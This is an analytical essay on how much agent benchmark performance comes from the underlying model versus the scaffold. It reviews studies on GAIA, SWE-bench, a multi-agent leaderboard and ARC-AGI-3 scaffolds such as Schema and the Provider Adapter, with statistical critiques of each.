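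The last row of the table shows a different limit. The 20 samples included formulations that would have improved 128 examples, but selection on three training examples reached only 106. Better selection would have helped more here than extra proposals did. The tool is good at checking whether a solution obeys the rules, but less good at identifying which formulation will work best on new examples.

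### A new result from generating and checking

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, was an early example of a loop of this kind producing new mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes the system and its results on several problems, including finding large cap sets. In eight dimensions, a cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line. Each point has eight coordinates that are 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap around at the edges. The largest cap set previously known had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

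The researchers wrote a short program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. The scaffold ran each version, measured the size of the resulting set, stored the better versions and put some of them into later prompts for the model to improve on. It used roughly a million samples.

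The scaffold provided the search method, the exact test and a record of what had worked, while the model proposed changes to the priority function. One series of these changes led to a construction that people had not found. Most of the model's proposals were useless, and only the test could identify the few good ones. The researchers had also framed the problem so that a small piece of code could make a large difference.

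Here the checker gives a score, which can do more than an accept-or-reject verdict. Suppose a good program needs three separate improvements, and the model proposes each one in one call out of a thousand. About one call in a billion would contain all three. If each improvement raises the score regardless of the order in which they arrive, and the scaffold keeps each one, the loop needs about 1,800 calls on average to collect all three. A loop can therefore find programs that independent sampling from the first prompt would almost never produce. But if the model never proposes one of the three, the loop will not find the complete program however long it runs.

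## How much of agent performance comes from the model and how much from the scaffold

Researchers estimate how much the model and the scaffold each contribute to performance by running several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. The comparisons below use tasks that involve tools, such as searching the web, reading files and fixing software. These tasks give a scaffold more to do than a short question with one answer.

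### Teams on divisible and sequential tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They kept the tools and instructions the same and changed how the agents were organised:

- A single agent does the whole task.
- Independent agents work separately, and the scaffold joins their outputs without voting or checking.
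- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the task, hands out the parts and combines the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the other agents exchange messages.

The table shows success rates for three of these arrangements, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Single agent (%) | Independent (%) | Centralised (%) |
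|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' research) | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34 | 35 | 28 |

Every kind of team beat the single agent on financial research but did much worse than it on PlanCraft. Kim and colleagues use transcripts to explain why. A question about a merger divides easily, so one agent can read the regulatory news, another can read the company's filings and another can assess the effects on operations. A single agent worked through these in turn and covered them less thoroughly. Making a diorite wall in PlanCraft only requires looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team needed only the agent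 that did the crafting, but it assigned another to research the recipe, which can be looked up instantly, and another to check the inventory, which every agent can see.

The gain on financial research may also reflect extra computation. Kim and colleagues say they gave all systems the same number of reasoning tokens. But they also report that centralised teams succeeded about as often overall as single agents, with less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so the teams used about three times as many tokens. The study also lacks a control that selects among repeated attempts, by majority vote or another method. On short questions, that control removed most of debate's apparent advantage.

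Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused in the transcripts, not failure rates. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks overall and single agents 53%, a ratio of only 1.2.

### The 45% threshold

According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. They call this capability saturation. The rule correctly predicted the result for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench.

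Other results in the same study fit the rule poorly. Single agents solved about a third of the tasks on both Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, but a centralised team scored 28 points higher than that on Finance Agent and 7 points lower on Terminal-Bench. On Finance Agent, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% as single agents, just above the threshold, and 79% as a centralised team. Whether the work can be divided seems to matter more than how well a single agent does it.

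The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weak. In the regression, the effect of adding agents is 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's score in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of roughly 45%. But the 95% interval for the 0.040 term runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

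The interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents also loses significance once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues say saturation survives this check, but the term that survives is the single agent's score by itself. Its positive sign shows that teams do well on tasks where single agents do well, which is not evidence of saturation. Some apparent saturation would also arise by chance, because when a single agent scores high by luck on a small set of tasks, a team on the same tasks will probably look worse by comparison.

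### A 28-point swing within one model

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds across five models and registered predictions before collecting the data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each system attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions three times each.

One scaffold was a ReAct loop. Another, Planner-Actor-Rater, has a planner that proposes steps, an actor that carries them out with tools, and a rater that accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. The same underlying model plays all three roles, and the rater has no answer key. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model writes one plan without using tools, and a fresh prompt then carries it out. The results on Level 2 were:

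| Model | ReAct (%) | Planner-Actor-Rater (%) | Planner-executor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
| Average | 57.1 | 72.4 | 69.2 |

Opus scored 28 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than with ReAct. Planner-Actor-Rater was the best scaffold for all three Claude models, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 did best with a plan and an executor. Opus scored far below GPT-5.5 in ReAct but above it in Planner-Actor-Rater, so a test that used only one scaffold could favor either model.

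The two scaffolds that outperformed ReAct also wrote less. Averaged over the models, ReAct produced 4,800 output tokens per attempt on Level 2, while Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-executor produced about 3,000 each. ReAct also made 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 for planner-executor. After a tool error, ReAct reached the right answer 38% of the time, Planner-Actor-Rater 57% and planner-executor 51%. Starace suggests that a rater can catch the consequences of an error and that a written plan may remain usable after one failed step, but did not test either explanation.

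A simpler explanation is that ReAct had different tools. It used a web browser, while the other two scaffolds used a text editor and a search tool, often the model provider's own. Browsing page by page takes more calls than a search that returns results directly, so the tools may account for part of ReAct's deficit and many of its extra calls. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct mix the effects of tools and loop structure.

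Opus's 28-point gain also depends on how one treats a software fault that ended many of the Claude models' attempts in the newer scaffolds. The table leaves out those attempts. If they count as wrong answers, the gain falls to 14 points. Leaving them out may make the newer scaffolds look better than they are, because the fault occurred in attempts long enough for the software to remove earlier web results, and long attempts probably involve harder questions.

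*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small test that changed only the scaffold setting. ReAct came last for all three models tested, and GPT-4o succeeded on 40.0% of tasks with ReAct and 66.7% with ordinary tool calls. This result is in the same direction as Starace's, but GPT-4o's difference is only 4 of 15 tasks.

### How a small share of variance can hide a large swing

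Researchers often summarise a grid of scores by splitting its variance into three parts. The first measures how much average scores differ between models, and the second measures how much they differ between scaffolds. The third combines noise with the interaction between model and scaffold, which is the extent to which scaffolds help some models more than others.

The scaffold's share of the variance can be misleading, as the two scaffolds in Starace's table that shared the same tools show. They averaged 72.4% and 69.2%, each 1.6 points from the overall average of 70.8%. Over ten scores, the squared differences for the scaffold add up to 10 × 1.6² ≈ 25, while those for the scores themselves add up to about 3,290, so the choice of scaffold explains less than 1% of the variance. Yet the same change of scaffold lowered Haiku's score by 26 points and raised Gemini's by 11. These effects mostly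 cancel in the averages and are counted instead as interaction between model and scaffold.

The split also changes with the models and scaffolds that researchers include. For the same Level 2 scores, the rounded shares are:

| Scores included | Model (%) | Scaffold (%) | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scaffolds with the same tools, five models | 87 | 1 | 12 |
| All three scaffolds, five models | 75 | 13 | 13 |
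| All three scaffolds, without Haiku | 24 | 54 | 22 |

Haiku is much weaker than the other models, so including it makes the choice of model look important. Among the other four, the choice of scaffold explains more than twice as much of the variance as the choice of model. No score changed between the second row and the third. A claim like "the model accounts for 75% of performance" is therefore true only of a particular set of models and scaffolds, and a study that includes weak models will tend to find that the model accounts for a large share.

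These percentages also depend on whether the analysis uses average scores or individual attempts. Each attempt is either right or wrong, and most of the variation between attempts comes from the difficulty of the question and from luck. As shares of all that variation, the scaffold's 13% in the second row would be about 2% and the model's 75% would be about 11%, even though the experiment is the same.

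In Kim and colleagues' results, too, gains on some benchmarks offset losses on others. How the agents were organised changed the score by 28 points or more on both financial research and PlanCraft, but average success rates across all benchmarks were similar: 46.6% for single agents, 46.3% for centralised teams and 47.7% for decentralised teams.

### Two readings of one leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a shared system for testing agents and recording their cost. The system runs models in scaffolds written for particular benchmarks and, on several benchmarks, in a generalist scaffold with the same set-up each time. Two teams have used its data to compare how much models and scaffolds matter, and they reached different conclusions.

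Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found in *Just a Wrapper?* that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did, after accounting for the benchmark and the price of each run. In some cases, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that falling model prices would take roughly two years to deliver the same saving.

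Because the analysis accounts for price, its result is about value for money and probably understates how much the model contributes to accuracy. Suppose a strong model costs $10 per run and scores 80%, and a weak one costs $1 and scores 40%. The analysis can attribute much of the 40-point gap to price, and so attribute less of it to the model. The scaffolds also ran with different sets of models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, but it ran with Anthropic's own models. Some of the performance that the analysis attributes to Claude Code may come from those models.

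In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 30,000 individual attempts from the leaderboard without adjusting for price. Pooling nine benchmarks, they estimated a probability of about 50% that models varied more than scaffolds. Most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds and none had more than three, so the data contain little information about how much scaffolds vary in general.

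They also measured how reliably the leaderboard ranks systems and models, on a scale from 0 to 1. For complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on every benchmark. For the underlying models, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. A leaderboard can therefore be an excellent guide for choosing which system to buy even when it doesn't reliably show which model is better.

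More tasks would do little to fix this. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models would rise only to

σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MA²/n),

where σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_MA² is the variance from scaffolds suiting some models better than others, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, two scaffolds give at most 1/(1 + 1/2) ≈ 0.67, and six give at most 0.86. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability from 0.148 to just 0.153.

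The two teams seem to disagree most about CORE-Bench Hard. Gundlach and colleagues found that the models that did best on it in one scaffold tended to do worse in Claude Code. Hardy and colleagues found that model rankings held up better across scaffolds on this benchmark than on any other. Both findings can be right, because the reversal involves only one pair of scaffolds and the models that ran in both, while the reliability estimate uses all the models and scaffolds on the benchmark. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found that two models kept their order only about 58% of the time when both changed scaffolds, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

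A scaffold's high score can also come from a fault in the test. The leaderboard's team ran an automated search of the transcripts and found data leakage in one scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, so they excluded its results. The scores alone might not have revealed the problem.

### Which tasks a scaffold solves

Two scaffolds with equal scores can solve different tasks. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five leading open-source coding scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on the same 300 software issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, and the others each solved between 102 and 119. Together they solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. The researchers conclude that much of what looks like a limit of the model is a limit of the scaffold, since the same model could solve the issue with another scaffold.

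But repeated runs of a single scaffold would also solve more issues between them than any one run. Suppose a scaffold always solves 45 of the issues, solves another 143 half the time and never solves the rest. One run solves about 117 issues, close to the average of the five scaffolds. Over five runs, the scaffold solves 45 + 143 × (1 − 1/32) ≈ 184 issues at least once and 45 + 143/32 ≈ 49 every time.

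Repeated runs of this invented scaffold nearly reproduce the reported overlap, even though its design never changes. Real scaffolds may vary less between runs, and Hao and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how much these five varied. The invented scaffold's total would usually vary by about six issues from run to run and would almost never reach 147, so the best scaffold really was better than the others. But the overlap does not show that each scaffold made a different set of issues solvable. Five runs of the best scaffold would be the right control.

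Hardy and colleagues provide better evidence that scaffolds change which tasks get solved, because they could check whether a scaffold did unusually well on the same task with several different models. They estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model, which is suggestive but well short of certain.

A user also can't get all 184 solutions just by running all five scaffolds. Each issue would have up to five candidate fixes, and picking the correct one requires a good checker, just as it does when choosing among repeated samples.

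### Whether stronger models gain less from scaffolds

In Starace's experiment, better models did not consistently depend less on their scaffold. Starace had predicted that they would, because a better model might already be able to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes without help. On Level 1, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest Claude model, was the most sensitive to its scaffold, and Starace rejected the prediction.

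On Level 2, the two scaffolds with the same tools differed by 26 points for Haiku, 11 for Gemini, 4 for GPT-5.5, about 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Apart from Gemini, the strong models did about equally well with either scaffold, and only Haiku, the weakest model, depended heavily on the choice. Haiku may have written poor plans that the executor could not revise, whereas Planner-Actor-Rater lets the planner try again. Opus's large gap across the three scaffolds is entirely between ReAct and the other two, so strong models may still depend a great deal on which tools they have, even if they depend less on how the scaffold divides the work.

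Gains measured in points can also be misleading, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to improve. On Level 2, the best scaffold removed 28% of ReAct's errors for Haiku, 46% for Sonnet, 63% for Opus, 54% for Gemini and 25% for GPT-5.5. These shares do not decline steadily with ability, although the difference in tools affects them too.

Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A scaffold that requires a written plan might add much less to a model that plans at length before acting, as happened with the workflows Li and colleagues tested. But the automatically designed teams in the study by Jwalapuram and colleagues showed their clearest gains with the strongest models.

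A scaffold's contribution can be important and still disappear from later comparisons, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. Once developers had trained models to reason step by step without being prompted, the gain from the prompt became part of the model's own score. An experiment on these newer models would attribute that gain to the model, although the idea first appeared outside it.

Training can also tie a model to a particular scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust each to suit the other, although they cannot tell from their data whether this has happened. If it has, Claude might do worse in other scaffolds, and Claude Code might do worse with other models. Splitting the credit between them would then make little sense, because the gain would come from the combination. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds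 to remain important or become more so, though they acknowledge that future models may build whatever tools they need.

Models can already write parts of agent scaffolds. In ReCreate, Claude Opus 4.5 read transcripts from a GPT-5-mini agent and revised the agent's instructions, tools and memory. Some lessons were simple, such as testing a statistical model on data it was not trained on. Others concerned the benchmark itself, such as checking that a software fix is not empty before submitting it. Claude developed each scaffold on about 20 tasks, and Hao and colleagues then tested it on the remaining tasks from the same benchmark. Over 13 sets of tasks, GPT-5-mini averaged 66.2% with these scaffolds and 59.3% with a hand-designed chain-of-thought scaffold.

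The scaffolds that GPT-5-mini revised itself did not beat the hand-designed ones in most domains, so the extra seven points seem to depend on Claude's ability to diagnose mistakes. In a grid of models and scaffolds, the whole gain would be attributed to the scaffold, even though a stronger model wrote that scaffold.

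## The same model under different scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar video games. The scaffolds differed in how much the model could remember from one move to the next, and neither gave it coding tools or hints about the games. Most of the games are secret, so ARC-AGI-3 tests the novelty limit more directly than public questions can. Several teams have also run the same models on it in very different scaffolds.

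### Games without instructions

A player of an ARC-AGI-3 game sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. In the game LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol that has to match one at the goal. Markers on the grid rotate or recolour the symbol. Moving uses up energy, which yellow stations restore. The player has to discover all of this by moving around.

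*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) sets out the design rules for the benchmark's games. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", so that a player's general knowledge helps as little as possible. Each game's first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished every level on their first attempt.

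The score rewards learning a game in few actions. An AI system scores (h/a)² on a level, where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the system takes. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 100 scores 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. But the foundation stops an official attempt at five times the baseline, so in practice a completed level scores at least 4%. A system that beats the baseline can score up to 115%.

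Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. If a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth and then gets stuck, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/21 = 33%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of its levels that the system completed, and the benchmark score is the average over all games.

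Only moves in the game count as actions, not thinking, running code or simulating moves, so a scaffold can raise the score by using more computation to make fewer moves. A score of 100% is better than most people manage, because the baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level and excludes everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48%.

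### Public and hidden games

The foundation published 25 of the games. It keeps another 55 semi-private for testing models through their developers' servers, and 55 fully private for a competition.

Scores on the public games are weaker evidence for several reasons. These games are easier. With the same scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them but 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Scaffold builders can also study the public games first. To show how little a public score can mean, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. A scaffold built around a few public games may fail on others, as one from Duke University did on some. Models trained after the games came out in March 2026 may also have seen solutions.

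The semi-private games avoid most of these problems, but a company could still train a model on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes this happened, on purpose or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned.

### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's official scaffold is minimal. It tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, passes it the grid, and carries the model's written reply over to the next turn. ARC Prize now calls this scaffold the Standard harness. Scores with it and with others developed as follows during 2026:

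| Date | Model | Games | Scaffold | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.5 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.4 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's two settings | 38.3 |
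| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models that the foundation tested at launch. In May, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7's score of 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

In November, ARC Prize's *Results* page added scores of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2, without naming the scaffold. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports scores by scaffold from the prize results of 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, while Gemini 4 Argon, a model from October, scored 97.5% and 49.8% respectively. Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%, so its 97.72% presumably came from an adapter.

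The rise from 0.5% in March to 100% in November therefore reflects both better models and a better scaffold. With the Standard harness alone, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about nine months. That increase is more than twice the 37 points Astra gained from its adapter, although the newer models may also have trained on more games like these.

### What the minimal scaffold threw away

OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished a full Pokémon game, did badly on the small puzzles in ARC-AGI-3. The model reasons privately before each move, and the official scaffold deleted that reasoning after the move. On the next turn, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. It had to work out the game again each turn, so every action took a long time.

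The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 grids. The human baseline on the public games averages 94 actions per level, so if a model took as many actions as that, the scaffold would have dropped the start of an average level before the model was halfway through.

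OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's private reasoning between moves. The other, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long, whereas the official scaffold cut off the beginning. Together they raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and reduced its output tokens to about a sixth. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

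The Decoder reported this as a win over Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% a few days earlier. But Opus 5 got its score on the harder semi-private games with the official scaffold, so the comparison shows very little. François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, told the site that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but that he considered it acceptable if the settings and costs are reported clearly.

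### Two readings of the Provider Adapter

ARC Prize then built a second official scaffold, the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features that a model's developer designed for it. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Adapter score (%) | Standard cost (thousand dollars) | Adapter cost (thousand dollars) |
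|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |

The adapter may supply an ability that Astra lacks, in which case the Standard score is the better measure of the model. Or the Standard harness may discard reasoning that Astra has already produced, in which case the adapter only prevents that loss.

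Most of the evidence favours the second reading. The adapter contains no rules, search or code interpreter, and everything it preserves came from the game or from Astra. The adapter also cost less at every level of effort. Where Astra solved a game with both scaffolds at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens in total with the adapter, so extra computation can't explain the gain. Astra's score rose steeply from low to maximum effort with the Standard harness, but effort made almost no difference with the adapter. We would expect this if Astra had been using much of its effort to redo reasoning from the previous move.

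With no reasoning effort, Astra should have little private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still raised its score by more than 61 points. A better record of the game itself may therefore matter as much as retained thoughts. With the Standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little, possibly because a model that can't think privately writes its thoughts into its reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. ARC Prize did not test this.

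The first reading is still partly right. A system that can build on its own conclusions over hundreds of moves can do things that a system without memory can't, as the theory of bounded inputs predicts. ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only notes that it chooses to write. Deciding what to write down is a skill, and models seem to differ in it. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were 20 points apart with the Standard harness and less than 3 points apart with adapters.

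But the human testers remembered their own thoughts between moves, and they had no notepad or code interpreter, so the adapter is the fairer condition for comparing models with people. The Standard harness has the advantage of treating all companies' models alike. With either scaffold, outsiders have to trust the developer to some extent. They can't read the hidden reasoning, and the foundation acknowledges that a model might use its own tools behind the company's interface.

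### Schema: writing the rules as a program

Some scaffolds do much more than preserve a model's thoughts. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe one that makes the model write down its theory of the game as a program, in the way that a scientist might turn observations into a theory that makes predictions. The model runs through four operations, in whatever order it chooses:

1. It writes a program P that turns the grid into objects and states what each action does to them. Given an internal state z, an observation o and an action a, the program returns a predicted next observation and a new internal state: P(z_t, o_t, a_t) = (ô_{t+1}, z_{t+1}).
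2. The scaffold replays every recorded move through the program and lists the predictions that were wrong, which the model uses to revise its rules.
3. The model picks a target, such as finishing the level or reaching a spot where it can test an uncertain rule. A search procedure then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the target inside the program. No simulated move counts towards the score.
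4. The scaffold carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch, it cancels the rest of the plan and returns control to the model.

In a replay of one level of LS20, the program correctly predicted 138 of 139 recorded moves. On the other move, the symbol the player was carrying touched a marker and turned from orange to blue, but the program predicted it would stay orange. After the model added a rule for colour-changing markers, the program predicted all 139 moves correctly. A search through 795 distinct simulated positions then found a 15-step route to the goal.

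Zeng and colleagues ran their models on the public games in three scaffolds. In the first, the official one, scores ranged from 1.2% to 20.2%, and no model won more than 6 of the 25 games. The second was each company's own coding scaffold, Claude Code or Codex, which lets the model keep notes and run programs.

| Model | Coding scaffold (%) | Schema (%) | Games won with Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
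| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4 | 86.1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4 | 91.8 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3 | 96.7 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7 | 99.2 | 25 |

Schema added 34 to 41 points to scores that were already far above those of the official scaffold. Some of this gain comes from efficiency rather than new solutions, since squaring the ratio magnifies the effect of wasted moves and Schema can try moves in its program without having them counted. But the number of games won also rose, from 14 to 25 for Fable 5 and from 15 to 25 for Sol at maximum effort. Fable 5 finished all 183 levels with 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

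These models are unlikely to have memorised the games. Their training data ended in January or February 2026, and all but three of the public games appeared in March. Those three were part of a 2025 preview, and leaving them out would change none of the Schema averages by much more than a point. However, the scaffold's designers had access to the public games, and outsiders cannot run their systems on the semi-private ones. Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema on two other game benchmarks, and those results are better evidence about whether it suits other tasks.

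They also don't report how many tokens each scaffold used on ARC-AGI-3. Some of Schema's advantage over Codex and Claude Code may therefore come from extra computation, although that could hardly explain all of it.

### Removing Schema's parts

To find out which parts of Schema matter, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time. They ran the tests with Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines, allowing up to 2,000 actions per game.

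| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9 |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3 |
| No search inside the program | 59.2 |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No stop at a wrong prediction | 52.4 |

Every removal lowered the score, but some of the differences may be due to chance. In the main experiment, the per-game results for the same model with the full version of Schema average 84.8% on the same ten games, 12 points higher than the 72.9% here. The limit of 2,000 actions probably doesn't explain this gap, because the levels completed in the main experiment took fewer than 1,000 actions in each of these games. If two runs of an unchanged system can differ by 12 points, the 11-point drop from removing the replay could be chance. The 20-point drop from removing the stop is better evidence of a real effect.

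The transcripts clarify what each part does. In AR25, a game about mirrors, the version without replay changed a rule to explain the current level, and the rule stopped working for an earlier level. The share of recorded moves that its program explained fell from 98% to 65%. With replay, Schema's final program explained 99.6%. Here the scaffold's feedback improved the rule itself, since this percentage doesn't depend on how well the agent then played.

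The search helped in a different way, by planning the route. On a later level of LS20, the version without search had a program that captured the rules well enough to predict all 252 moves recorded so far. But the model planned its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for full Schema. Much of the benefit of search may therefore come from calculation rather than abstraction, much as a Python interpreter helped with the Tower of Hanoi.

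Stopping a plan when a prediction proves wrong prevents wasted actions. In LS20, for example, the version without this feature planned 43 actions on the assumption that an energy station could be reused. The station vanished when the player left it on the first action, but the agent carried out the other 42 anyway and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after its plan had already gone wrong.

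Writing rules as a program instead of prose seems to help when the rules involve exact geometry. In CN04, the player joins pieces by their connectors without overlapping them, and one piece grows. The agent that wrote prose repeatedly reconsidered how the connectors worked and needed 1,219 actions for one level. Schema listed the possible arrangements under explicit constraints and needed 279.

Rodionov (2026) similarly acknowledges, in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models ...?*, that it was unclear which part of an earlier agent of his made it work, because it combined a program of the game, regular simplification and exact replay. He followed up by building four agents that add these parts step by step, starting from one that keeps only written notes.

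### NVIDIA's single agent

A team at NVIDIA reached similar scores with a simpler scaffold. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) presents a general framework in which an agent is an ordinary Python object and the model acts by writing Python. For ARC-AGI-3, the team gave the agent about 50 lines of instructions to write one function that reduces the grid to the few facts that matter and another that predicts the effect of each action, then to check every prediction against what happens. The agent can also store memories and look them up later.

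The team had previously used six specialised agents that shared a model of the game, with 1,821 lines of role instructions and a 4,690-line checking program. A single agent replaced all of this, and Furgale and colleagues report a better trade-off between score and cost. Separate roles don't seem to have been necessary here or in the equal-budget experiments on short questions.

They ran the public games with a limit of two hours:

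| Model | Instructions | Memory | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Model the game in code | Plain text files | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Form and test hypotheses | Memory system | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Model the game in code | Memory system | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Model the game in code | Memory system | 85.1 |

The memory system added 11.8 points and the instruction to write a model of the game added 8.5, though each figure rests on one run per game. Changing the underlying model from GPT-5.5 to Sol added 34.9 points. In the official scaffold, the two models scored 0.4% and 7.8% on the semi-private games, so this scaffold widened the gap from 7 points to 35. A weak model seems to gain less from instructions to write a theory of the game, presumably because its theories are worse or take it longer to find.

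The results from different teams can now be lined up for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games:

| Scaffold | What the model has | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Its past moves and short notes | 13.3 |
| OpenAI's two settings | Its own reasoning and a summary of the game so far | 38.3 |
| Codex | Files, code and shell commands | 62.3 |
| NVIDIA's agent | Code, a memory system and instructions to model the game | 85.1 |
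| Schema | Code, replay, search and a stop at wrong predictions | 96.7 |

The teams used different time limits and budgets, so the score differences between rows are approximate. Preserving the model's earlier reasoning and observations accounts for about 25 of the 83 points between the top and bottom rows. The scaffolds in the remaining rows let the model compute with its ideas and check them.

Not every scaffold helps this much. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that, as of the end of June, Claude Opus 4.7 had scored only 5.2% with the general-purpose OpenClaw scaffold. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results on the public games, an agent that searched its game logs with Python had reached 50.2% by mid-March. In April, an automatically evolved team of agents scored 12.3% for $5,300, while a single agent with a memory file scored 43.9%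 for $1,406.

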